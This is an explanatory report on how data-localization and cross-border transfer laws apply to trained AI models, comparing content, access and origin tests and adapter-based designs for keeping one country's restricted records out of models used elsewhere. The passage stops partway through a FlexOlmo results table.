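# Enforcing jurisdiction-bound data restrictions inside trained models and AI agents

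## Data rules with borders, and where data goes in an AI system

Many governments restrict where organisations may keep certain data, or who abroad may receive it. Most of these rules concern personal data such as names, account numbers and health records, though some cover government files or readings from connected devices. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) cites a count of 172 countries and autonomous regions that, by 2024, had rules that limit or complicate sending personal data abroad. Such rules fit files and databases fairly well, but an AI model learns from records and keeps what it learned in its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Whether anyone can still enforce a border rule at that point depends partly on the kind of rule.

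### Localization, residency, transfer and segregation

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a given territory. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data*, a 2018 directive from the country's central bank, is a strict and fairly clear example. It requires payment companies to keep all their payment data "in a system only in India", so that supervisors can always reach it. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* FAQ lists the data covered: customers' names and phone numbers, account details, PINs and one-time passwords, and the amount and time of each transaction. A company may process a payment abroad, but it must then return the data to India and delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. The directive still applies, and the Reserve Bank of India's *Master Direction on Regulation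 of Payment Aggregator (PA)* (2025) extends it to payment aggregators, the firms that collect customers' payments on behalf of merchants.

China's main data localization duty applies to operators of critical information infrastructure, such as energy and telecoms networks. They must store in China the personal information and "important data" they collect or generate there (Geopolitechs, *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*). That duty was Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law. An amended version took effect in January 2026 and renumbered some articles (Zhang, *China*, Law Library of Congress, 2026), so older citations may no longer match. A draft regulation would put a similar duty on companies that handle personal information on a large scale (Reed Smith, *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers*).

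Until July 2025, Russia required companies collecting its citizens' personal data to record and store it using databases in Russia. The new text, quoted alongside the old one in B1's *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025), instead forbids using databases outside Russia for those steps "when personal data is collected". Lawyers disagree about how much the new rule prohibits. B1, a Russian advisory firm, thought the change might rule out keeping a second copy abroad, which lawyers had previously thought was allowed. SEAMLESS Legal's *Toughening the requirement for localisation of personal data* (2025) interprets the ban as covering only collection and still allowing later transfers.

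Later legislation favours the second reading. In July 2026 Russia amended its procedure for sending personal data abroad, which suggests that such transfers are allowed. Kurbanov and Mikheeva, who also co-wrote the SEAMLESS note, describe the procedure in *Cross-border transfer of personal data in Russia* (2026). The exporter notifies the regulator, Roskomnadzor, and may start at once if the destination is on the regulator's list of adequate countries. Otherwise it waits ten business days for a possible objection. Short summaries tend to omit these details. For example, *Data and AI governance* (Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay, 2025) describes the Russian law as requiring storage and processing within national borders, which is broader than the law's text.

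Data residency is a weaker idea, meaning only that data is stored or processed in a named place, or that a provider promises it will be. A company may pay a cloud provider to keep its files in Frankfurt even though no law requires it. Residency becomes binding through contracts, including government contracts. Since 2015, US defence procurement rules have required cloud contractors to keep defence-related government data on American territory (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026, *The Digital Trade Data Heist*). A promise about location does not by itself restrict who can log in from elsewhere.

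Rules on cross-border transfer address that gap. A cross-border transfer means sending data to someone in another jurisdiction or making it available to them, so an engineer abroad who opens a record on a domestic server may cause a transfer without moving any file. The best-known transfer rules are in Chapter V of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data may flow freely to a country once the European Commission has found its protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. For other destinations, the exporter needs another legal basis, such as standard contractual clauses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* notes that the EU has also begun to write localization into law, in its regulation on health data.

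China has a local storage duty but allows exports through a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, a standard contract filed with it, or certification. The certification rules took effect in January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Companies outside critical infrastructure that export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people need none of the three, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026*. India will require large handlers to keep in the country whatever personal data the government specifies, and will place conditions on other exports, according to Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. These requirements take effect in May 2027, according to Chambers and Partners' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Regime Takes Effect*.

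The United States restricts data by recipient. A Justice Department rule, in effect since 8 April 2025, limits access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk and to some government-related data. It applies to six countries of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) and to people and companies tied to them. The server's location matters much less, because a company could break the rule by giving a contractor tied to one of these countries a login to a database that stays in Ohio.

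Segregation means keeping data under different rules in separate systems, so that neither affects the other. None of the laws above orders this outright for data. The Reserve Bank of India's answers come closest: data on domestic payments must stay only in India, while a copy of the domestic part of a cross-border payment may also sit abroad. A bank that handles both kinds has to be able to tell them apart, and the simplest way is to store them apart. (The central bank's 2025 direction does contain an express separation duty, but for money: firms handling cross-border payments may not mix inward and outward funds.)

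People also disagree about what counts as "localization." Rangel and colleagues, who want governments to have more room to regulate, complain that industry lobbyists use the word for any limit on data flows. The difference between limiting transfers and requiring local storage or processing matters legally. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has one article against restricting transfers and another against requiring local computing facilities.

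### What the rules do to the location of computing

There is some evidence that transfer rules change where computing happens. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tracked data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They used a language model to grade each country's general privacy law on a seven-step scale, from no rule on transfers (the United States) to prior approval for every transfer (China). By the end of the period, 71 countries had a law at least as strict as the GDPR. They compared the change in openings after each country tightened its law with the trend in countries that had not tightened theirs by then.

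Across all countries, the estimated effect is about two-thirds of an extra data centre a year, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In economies weighted towards consumer-facing industries, it is about 1.3 extra a year, a rise of one-third. There was no response among cryptocurrency mining sites, which do not depend on personal data. This counts against the idea that governments were just trying to attract every sort of data centre at the same time.

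The result for consumer-facing economies is shaky. It loses statistical significance when Kässi and Lehdonvirta correct for having tested several subgroups (p = 0.18), and regains it when they also cap the most extreme values (p = 0.001). The scale leaves out rules for single sectors, so India is rated as allowing nearly free data flows despite its payments directive. The study also measures data centres, not what runs inside them. Kässi and Lehdonvirta point out that a country could gain data centres under such rules and still rely on foreign hardware for frontier AI.

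### Why a database can comply

A local data centre helps a company comply with a localization rule because a database keeps each customer's data in a row that the company can locate. Each row has a key, such as an account number, and sits on particular disks, so the company can establish which country it is in. The company can find the row with a query, delete it, and run a second query to confirm that it has gone. Backups and forgotten spreadsheets make this messier in practice, but better bookkeeping fixes those problems. No company could meet India's 24-hour deadline without being able to find every foreign copy.

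A hypothetical payments company holds 1,000,000 customer records from Country A, whose law forbids them to leave A, and 4,000,000 from Country B, whose law sets no such limit. Country A's law is stricter than India's because it allows no temporary copy abroad. If the company used only databases, it could easily comply by keeping one in each country and blocking access to A's from outside A. But it wants to train one shared language model on all 5,000,000 records. It also wants a support assistant that searches company documents before it answers, and an agent, which is a model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks such as issuing refunds.

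### How training turns records into weights

Training the shared model would go roughly like this:

1. Software writes each record out as text and cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces of words or numbers.
2. The model receives the start of a record and gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. The training program checks which token actually came next and computes the loss, a number that is larger the less probability the model gave to that token.
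4. For each weight, the program works out which small change would lower the loss. It averages these changes over a batch of records, adjusts the weights slightly, and moves on to the next batch.

In symbols, one update is

θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, B is the number of records in the batch, ℓ(xᵢ; θ) is the loss on record xᵢ, ∇ℓ (the gradient) lists how that loss changes with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

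Suppose the company trains on random batches of 1,000 records. One pass through the data takes 5,000 updates, and an average batch holds 200 records from Country A and 800 from Country B. The chance that a given batch has no records from Country A is about 1 in 10⁹⁷. Virtually every update therefore combines data from both countries and spreads their combined influence across the whole model.

The company also cannot subtract Country A's contribution after training. A toy model with a single weight shows why. The weight starts at 0, and each record moves it halfway towards that record's value. A record from A with the value 10 moves the weight to 5, and a record from B with the value 2 then moves it to 3.5. Subtracting the 5 that A's record added leaves −1.5, but training on B's record alone would have given 1. The subtraction fails because A's record changed the weight that B's record then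 acted on, which changed the effect of B's record. Anyone can redo this calculation without A's record, but in a large model the same dependence runs through billions of weights and thousands of updates.

No weight therefore belongs to one record, and an engineer cannot point to one part of the file as the place where a given customer's data is stored. The data may still be recoverable, since models sometimes reproduce training sequences word for word. Together, the weights are an ordinary file with a location, which the company can copy or delete. If the company brought Country B's records into Country A, trained the model there and kept the file there, no restricted data would have crossed the border. The difficulty starts when it wants to run the same model on servers in Country B, because whether copying the file there exports the 1,000,000 records is both a legal and a technical question.

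### Where else the data ends up

Data goes into the weights, but also into other places that the assistant and the agent create. Some of these are much more like a database than others.

| Place | What it holds | Can the company find and delete one customer's data there? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The shared model, plus checkpoints, the copies saved during training | No; it can only delete whole files |
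| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights, trained on top of a model that stays unchanged | No, but it can discard an adapter and keep the main model |
| Retrieval stores | Searchable documents, each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning | Yes, if every embedding keeps a link to its document |
| Caches and logs | Temporary copies of prompts and partial computations; saved questions and answers | Often, though copies scatter and outside vendors may hold some |
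| Agent memory | Notes, summaries and histories that the agent keeps between steps or sessions | Sometimes; a summary may blend several customers |
| Derived models and synthetic data | Models trained on the first model's outputs; artificial records that it generates | Rarely; an artificial record has no key leading back to a real one |

Data about one customer in Country A can end up in all six places. Her payment history goes into the training data for the shared model and for an adapter tuned to Country A. When she complains about a refund, the company adds her complaint to the documents that the assistant searches. The assistant quotes the complaint in an answer, and the company logs the answer. The agent handles the refund and saves a note that she has disputed charges before. Months later an engineer uses the logs to train a smaller, cheaper model. If the company then deletes her row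 from the customer database, all of these traces remain.

The company can use much the same methods for the complaint and the log entry as for the database. It can record where each copy is stored, restrict who can open it, and delete it on request. The smaller model is harder to handle, partly because it looks harmless. A team in Country B could receive that model, or a set of synthetic customers generated by the shared model, without ever having access to Country A's database. Nothing in the file would show that restricted data had gone into it.

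## Deciding whether a restriction follows the data into a model

Country A's law forbids moving customer records out of the country but does not mention models. Before the payments company copies its shared model to servers in Country B, someone has to decide whether the ban also covers the model's weights. Regulators and courts elsewhere have faced similar questions, and their answers fall roughly into three tests. Under a content test, the ban covers the model if it still holds the restricted data. Under an access test, the ban covers the model if someone barred from the data could use the model to obtain it. Under an origin test, the ban covers the model if it was built from unlawfully moved data, regardless of what it reveals today.

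Lawyers do not use these labels, and one law can contain more than one of the tests. For example, EU privacy law has the most detailed content test, but it also lets a regulator order a company to erase a model because of how the company trained it.

### Whether the weights still hold personal data

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. When a company sends a model's weights outside the EU, the GDPR's transfer rules in Chapter V apply if the weights count as personal data, but not if they are anonymous.

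The data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany, argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training cuts text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, so nothing in the model file relates to a particular person. On this view, people have the right to ask a company to correct or delete an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself. The authority also concluded that a company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it. If Country A's regulator agreed, the payments company could copy its weights to Country B as soon as training finished.

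The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different position five months later. Ireland's regulator had asked it for a common view because the national authorities had none. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board accepts that weights are not records in the ordinary sense, but concludes that training data can remain "absorbed" in them and that information can relate to a person even when only software can read it. It therefore says authorities should judge each model separately.

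The technical evidence favours the board here. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that when a model can reproduce a training passage word for word, its weights must encode that passage in some form. It also warns against general statements about how much models memorize, which counts equally against Hamburg's blanket rule and the claim that a model contains everything in its training data.

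Models designed to give out personal data about the people in their training set fail the board's test. The EDPB's examples include a model that imitates one person's voice. The payments company's assistant would also fail if the company trained the model to recite a customer's payment history on request.

Any other model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal training data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface, is "insignificant". The likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data. The board considers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and what other information an attacker could get.

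The difference between direct extraction and queries matters a good deal when a company exports a model. A filter that blocks account numbers in the assistant's answers lowers the risk from queries, but it doesn't stop a recipient who has the weights from running them without the filter.

The owner has to prove that the anonymisation worked. Authorities will look at how it chose and trimmed the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training), and how it tested the finished model against known attacks. The EDPB cautions that a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Authorities may accept lighter testing for a model that only employees can use than for one open to the public. If the owner's documents do not convince an authority that the anonymisation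 worked, the authority can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance without extracting a record itself.

### What happens after unlawful training

Ireland's regulator also asked what happens to a model if its developer had no legal basis for using the training data. The EDPB considered three scenarios.

A company may unlawfully train a model on personal data and then deploy it while the model still retains that data. An order about the training can then affect the deployment. If an authority tells the company to delete certain data, the company cannot keep processing that data inside the model. Without such an order, authorities assess the deployment case by case. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" has to weigh them against the interests of the people whose data it used, and the unlawful training counts against it.

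In another, a different company acquires the model with the personal data still in it. That company must be able to show that its own use is lawful. The board expects it to check where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has found an infringement, and to check more thoroughly when the deployment poses greater risks. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems sign a declaration that their system complies with data protection law. The board would consider the declaration but would not treat it as conclusive. A separate company in Country B that received the shared model would probably also need more than the seller's assurance.

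The third scenario, in which the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, is the most favourable to the model's owner. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training should not affect later use by the developer or by whoever bought the model from it. Authorities can still penalise the developer for the training, and they should not accept a claim of anonymity without evidence. The GDPR also still covers any new personal data that users type in.

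The opinion covers only training that lacked a legal basis, and does not analyse breaches of Chapter V, the GDPR's rules on transferring data abroad. A company might collect data lawfully, export it unlawfully and train a model on it abroad. The board's reasoning seems to apply to that case too, because it depends on the GDPR not applying to anonymous information, whatever was wrong with the earlier processing, but a cautious company would not treat the point as settled.

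### Anonymous for one company, personal for another

Whether a model passes the content test could depend on which company holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in July 2026, follow the EU Court of Justice in treating anonymity as something that can vary between parties. In one example, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. The hospital may still know who the patients are, but whether the excerpts are anonymous for the institute depends on whether the institute could find out.

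Suppose the shared model sometimes produces an internal customer number followed by a week of payments. The payments company can match that number to a name. An independent research firm in Country B that cannot obtain the matching table perhaps could not, so the model might be anonymous for that firm. This reasoning fails if the model produces names or phone numbers, because anyone can use those to identify a customer.

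It also fails if the recipient works on the company's behalf. The EDPB judges a service provider's data from the perspective of the client that decides how and why to process it. A subsidiary in Country B that only hosts the model on its parent's instructions could not call the model anonymous just because the matching table is in Country A.

If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to a third party, and nobody can rule out that the third party could identify people, the data counts as personal both for that transfer and for the recipient, even if the recipient could never have identified anyone alone. Model weights are easy to copy, so an exporter would have to consider everyone who might plausibly receive them.

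The people who might try to identify customers include foreign intelligence agencies and criminals, although the EDPB does not expect a company to consider every such actor in every case. A legal ban on identifying people usually counts in the exporter's favour, but evidence that nobody enforces the ban, or that others have broken it in comparable situations, can outweigh it. A contractual ban counts for less and can only supplement technical measures, so a company exporting a model cannot rely solely on a clause that forbids the buyer to probe it. This approach also fits the concerns behind many border rules, since a government that restricts exports may be worried about those same foreign agencies.

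The draft distinguishes between what a dataset or model shows about people in general and what it holds about one person. A bank might learn from old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, then apply this to a new applicant who is not in the data. The conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but the old loan data can still be anonymous. When it is unclear how someone reached a conclusion, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the data or model, one produced with a given person's record and one without. If the conclusion follows only from the version with the record, it depends on that person's data. For a large model, this would require another training run for each customer tested, which few companies could afford.

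A finding of anonymity can also go out of date. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and money needed to identify people, and if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again. A company can reassess a model on its own servers every year, but it has much less control over a copy it sent abroad two years earlier.

These guidelines are still a draft, and the legal definition they rely on may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which included a GDPR definition of personal data that depends on who holds the data. Any definition that EU legislators adopt takes precedence over the board's guidance.

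### The same dispute in copyright law

Courts in copyright cases have reached opposite conclusions on a closely related question, whether a model's weights contain copies of the works in its training data. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, and against OpenAI. It found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, which had also appeared in its outputs. The same month, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' argument that Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Both are first-instance rulings, which higher courts can overturn.

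The rulings conflict less than they appear to because they concern different models, kinds of work and statutes. A model could hold one song word for word while holding no particular photograph. US courts have not yet decided the question, according to Lemley and Cooper. The courts have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing "derivative work" of everything in its training data. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in weights to be a fixed copy.

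Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take a functional approach and find that a copy exists only where someone can extract the work without much difficulty. They think current law leads to this result but call it unsatisfying as policy. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented AI companies, including Stability AI, in some of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

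On their account, if weights contain a copy of a book, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if nobody ever asks the model for the book. By the same logic, if the shared model holds Country A's records, the company exports them when it copies the file to Country B, whether or not any employee there ever prompts the model.

The comparison with copyright is limited because copyright protects expression, so courts compare the output with the original work for similarity. Personal data rules protect facts about people, and a single account number can be enough to trigger them. The EDPB even counts inaccurate information about a person as personal data when someone infers it from a model. A company that defeats a copyright claim could therefore still lose a privacy claim.

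### Whether a barred person could get the data out

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data applies an access test and uses the term "covered persons" for people and companies tied to a country of concern. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) gives an example in which a US subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot in the United States on Americans' bulk health data. The chatbot can reveal that data in answer to queries, though this is not its main use. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company.

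The subsidiary has broken the rule, even though it sent no database abroad and its licence grants no right to the training data. It knows, or should know, that its parent could use prompts to get the health data from the chatbot. A chatbot licence does not necessarily give the customer access to training data, but this one does. The rule classes licensing access to data as data brokerage, which no US company may knowingly engage in with a covered person.

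"Knowingly" here covers what a company "reasonably should have known" as well as what it did know. Researchers have shown for years that language models can reproduce training data, so a company that trained on bulk health records and never tested for leaks would have trouble claiming it didn't know of the risk. The Justice Department has said that sellers would generally not be liable if they took reasonable measures and their customers still deceived them about their ownership. The same reasoning ought to help a company that tested its chatbot properly and found no leaks, though the department's example does not cover that case.

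The US rule is stricter than the EU's test because it applies even if a company has anonymised, de-identified or encrypted the data. In the Justice Department's view, others can often re-identify such data by combining several datasets, and even data without names can reveal patterns of military or medical interest. A chatbot that recited health histories without names might be anonymous for some recipients under the EU's draft guidelines and still fall under the US rule.

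On small quantities the US rule is more lenient. Outside a separate category of government-related data, it applies only above certain thresholds:

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location data | 1,000 devices |
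| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

A company has to add up its dealings with the same foreign party over the previous 12 months, so it cannot avoid a threshold by splitting a large transfer into small ones. If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies.

It is unclear how to count people toward the threshold when their data sits inside a model. The chatbot in the example can disclose "the bulk" health data, which suggests that a customer could obtain more than 10,000 people's records. Many models trained on millions of people's records would reveal far fewer than that. Such a model falls below the threshold if only the records it can reveal count, but on a broader reading the training set is the bulk data and any means of access to it counts. The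 official examples cannot settle the question because they illustrate the rule without altering its text. A company with such a model could ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion.

The rule also covers less direct arrangements. In another of its examples, an online gambling company has trained an algorithm on users' personal identifiers, and the algorithm may reveal them. A US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern licenses the algorithm to get that data, then shares the algorithm with its parent. The rule prohibits this as evasion. When a US company sells data to a foreign buyer who is not a covered person, the contract must forbid the buyer from passing the data on to a covered person, and the seller must report any known or suspected breach within 14 days. By the logic of the chatbot example, a European customer's subscription would need the same clause if the chatbot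 can reveal bulk data.

Covered persons can also gain access by working for a company, supplying services to it or investing in it. The rule generally allows those arrangements if the company follows prescribed security requirements. A US counterpart of the payments company would also need to check the exemption for transfers that are an ordinary part of financial services, including payment processing and fraud detection. A fraud model shared with a foreign payment processor would be more likely to qualify than a general support chatbot.

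### Whether someone built the model from unlawfully moved data

In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025), ordered Alipay's Singapore company to destroy a model because of how the company had obtained the data behind it. The regulator had investigated Alipay together with Apple and Kakao Pay, a Korean payments company. Alipay processed payments between the other two and gave each Kakao Pay user a score that estimated whether the user had enough money to cover purchases in Apple's App Store.

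Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent data about its own users to Alipay three times so that Alipay could build the scoring model. The data covered about 16 million people and 24 types of information, including phone numbers, email addresses, balances and the number of payments over the previous seven days. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent further data every day, covering about 40 million people in all. Alipay used it to calculate scores and update the model. Apple users made up less than a fifth of those who had registered Kakao Pay as a payment method, but Kakao Pay also sent data on Android users.

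None of these users had properly consented to the transfers. The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) for sending the data. It fined Apple about 2.4 billion won, mainly for failing to tell users that Alipay processed their data abroad. It did not fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the model. The commission reasoned that the model was built from data that had been unlawfully provided and exported, and that destroying it would deal with the root cause. Its announcement contains no finding that anyone could extract a user's balance from the model, and an origin test does not require such a finding.

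On 11 June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed all of Kakao Pay's claims against its own penalties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. Kakao Pay had argued that it merely passed information to a partner to help Apple build a system against fraudulent payments. The court found that Alipay was working for Apple, not Kakao Pay, so Kakao Pay had in effect given its users' data to Apple, a third party abroad. Apple had used the scores for its own decisions, such as whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases singly or in batches. As of 22 June Kakao Pay's lawyers were considering an appeal.

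The judgment strengthens the finding that the transfers were unlawful, and the deletion order depends on that finding. But the lawsuit concerned Kakao Pay's fine and the orders addressed to Kakao Pay, so the court did not have to decide whether destroying Alipay's model was justified. The ruling may matter more for companies that send data to foreign AI suppliers and describe this as outsourcing. Asia Business Daily quotes people in the industry who fear that such transfers will no longer count as outsourcing if the supplier runs the data through its own algorithms.

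The argument for destroying models is mainly about incentives. If regulators could not order a model destroyed, a company could export data illegally, train on it, delete the data, pay a fine and keep the model, which is the most valuable product of the breach. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the Korean order works because it takes away what the developer hoped to profit from.

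The argument against destroying the payments company's model is that it would be disproportionate. The PIPC describes a model built on Kakao Pay's data, and destroying it removed little that anyone had obtained lawfully. But four-fifths of the payments company's training records come from Country B, which sets no limit on exports, and destroying its model would also erase what the company learned from those records. The Korean decision gives little guidance on such mixed models.

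The same regulator does not seem to require model deletion every time. In April 2025 it ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to stop unlawful data transfers from its chatbot app and delete the data it had already exported. The IAPP commentary lists several other requirements in that order, but destroying a model is not among them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began ordering deletions earlier. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The FTC objected to how the companies had obtained or used the data, and it did not have to show that the models could reproduce anyone's photo or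 weight. The Korean order follows the same logic, but it is more relevant here because it was based partly on an unlawful transfer, while neither FTC case was about borders.

Min writes that European regulators have so far concentrated on the underlying data. But the EDPB accepts that an authority can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, if the unlawful part cannot be erased separately, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, the cost, and whether the company could retrain without the unlawful records. Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data, but whether it could replace retraining is a separate technical question. The board also mentions an Italian provision that bans the use of data processed in breach of data protection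 rules. So even within the EU, some regulators could still act against an anonymous model that was developed with unlawfully processed data.

### Three tests, one shared model

Country A's regulator could plausibly adopt any of these tests, and the payments company's position would depend on which one the regulator chose. The table assumes that the access test bars everyone in Country B and copies the US threshold of 10,000 people for financial data.

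| What the company does | Content test | Access test | Origin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in A and keeps the model there; staff in B can query it and could obtain 20,000 customers' records | The weights have not left A, but each answer containing a record is an export | Breach | No breach in the training |
| Trains in A and copies the weights to B; an attacker there could recover 100 customers' records | Breach | Depends on how the regulator counts | No breach in the training |
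| Sends A's records to B and trains there; afterwards nobody can extract or query any of them | The model is free to use, though the export was unlawful | The model is free to use, though the export was unlawful | The regulator can order the company to destroy the model |
| Trains in A, shows that nobody can extract or query any record, then copies the weights to B | No breach | No breach | No breach |

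In the second case, the model leaks data about 100 of the 1,000,000 customers in Country A, or 0.01 per cent, which the company might reasonably consider a good result. Under the content test, even one exposed customer is too many. Under the access test, the company could argue that it is far below the threshold of 1 per cent, or 10,000 customers. The regulator could reply that all 1,000,000 records the company trained on should count.

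Each test also requires different evidence. For a content test, the company needs results from attacks on the weights themselves, because anyone who receives the file can do more than chat with the model. For an access test, it needs a list of who can use the model, where they are and who controls their employers, along with results showing what they could obtain. For an origin test, it needs records of where each batch of data was during training and the legal basis for moving it there. In the third case, those records would only confirm the breach, and no later test of the model could undo it.

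## Keeping restricted data separate during training

The payments company could avoid most of these disputes if nothing trained on Country A's records left Country A. But a model that never learns from those records may serve customers worse, and running separate systems costs money. Engineers have proposed several compromises. The strictest shares nothing between countries. The loosest, federated learning, keeps the records in the country they came from but sends abroad what a model learned from them.

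### One model per country

The company could train one model in Country A on A's 1,000,000 records and another in Country B on B's 4,000,000, so that nothing crosses the border.

The main drawback of separate training is lower model quality. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) took a general model trained on public web text and continued training seven copies, each on one kind of text, such as news, maths or computer code. Across 31 tasks, the copies averaged between 29.5 and 41.8 points. All of them did worse than the general model, which scored 42.4, because each copy lost ability outside its own subject. A model that combined all seven scored 52.4. Splitting data by country would probably reduce quality less, since one country's payment records look much like another's, while news articles look nothing like code.

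Training each country's model from scratch would also mean paying to teach ordinary language to every model separately. The general model in these experiments learned from 1 trillion tokens, and each copy learned from another 50 billion, a twentieth as many. Sharing the general model therefore saves most of the money, and it doesn't violate cross-border data restrictions if the data used to train it is unrestricted.

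Complete separation can still fail if the company sorts its records badly. When a customer in A pays a customer in B, the payment may appear in both countries' databases. The company has to decide before training whether B's copy counts as restricted data, because it can't remove a record from B's model afterwards. Training B's model on answers from A's model would also pass on some of what A's model learned.

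### A shared base with a local adapter

A cheaper design uses the same base model everywhere and adds a small adapter in each country that needs one. The usual kind is a low-rank adapter, often called LoRA. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights, or matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. Instead of changing them, the company leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, U and V, whose product it adds to W:

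W_adapted = W + U·V

If U is 4,096 by 16 and V is 16 by 4,096, the adapter has rank 16. Each thin matrix holds 65,536 numbers, so the company trains 131,072 in total, or 0.8 per cent as many as the original matrix holds. A model with 128 such matrices would need an adapter of about 16.8 million numbers, or a file of roughly 34 megabytes.

U·V needs fewer numbers, but it can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that matters by compressing six of Ai2's specialised models into low-rank adapters. With a suitable rank, the adapters for code, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts slightly outperformed the full-size versions. Maths was harder to compress and did best at rank 2,048, where U and V together would hold as many numbers as a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Reasoning tasks generally needed higher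 ranks than tasks that mainly tested knowledge. An adapter that learns how customers in Country A describe failed payments could probably be small.

The payments company would first train the base model in Country B on public text and B's records. It would then copy the base to Country A and train the adapter there on A's records. The adapter would stay in A, so the base would be the only model file to cross the border. Customers in A would get answers from the base and the adapter together, on servers in A, while customers in B would get answers from the base alone.

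This arrangement can pass all three legal tests at once. It passes the content test because the company never trained the copy in B on A's restricted data. It passes the access test because people in B can query only that copy, and the origin test because neither A's records nor anything computed from them has left A. The evidence is also simpler, because the company needs to show which records went into which file and who can reach the adapter, but doesn't have to prove that an attack on B's model would fail.

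If the company had already trained the base on all 5,000,000 records, adding an adapter in A would not change the copy in B. The company also has to retrain the adapter in A each time it replaces the base, because the adapter was fitted to the old weights.

Country B is at a disadvantage because its model learns from 4,000,000 records, while Country A's learns from all 5,000,000. The training of B's model also won't cover a type of fraud that has so far appeared only in A. If Country B also restricted data exports, the base model could use only public or otherwise unrestricted data, and each country would have its own adapter.

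The design usually fails in day-to-day operations. It is easy to accidentally copy a 34-megabyte file into a foreign backup or upload it to a shared model library. An engineer in B who logs in to fix A's assistant can query the adapter. If the assistant sends its logs to B, those logs may contain customers' details even though the weights never left A.

### Expert modules that owners train themselves

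FlexOlmo, Ai2's combined model, uses larger modules than adapters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data, but Shi and colleagues wanted each data owner to train an expert without sharing its data.

Each owner starts with the same public model and copies the model's expert blocks. The owner then trains only that copy and its routing vector, a list of numbers that determines when the router chooses the expert. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public one, the experts also work reasonably well with each other, even though they were never trained together. To assemble the final model, someone collects the experts and stacks their routing vectors. With the public expert and seven others,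 FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights, of which it uses 20 billion at a time.

| Model | Average over all tasks | Maths | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Maths expert alone | 41.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Code expert alone | 30.7 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
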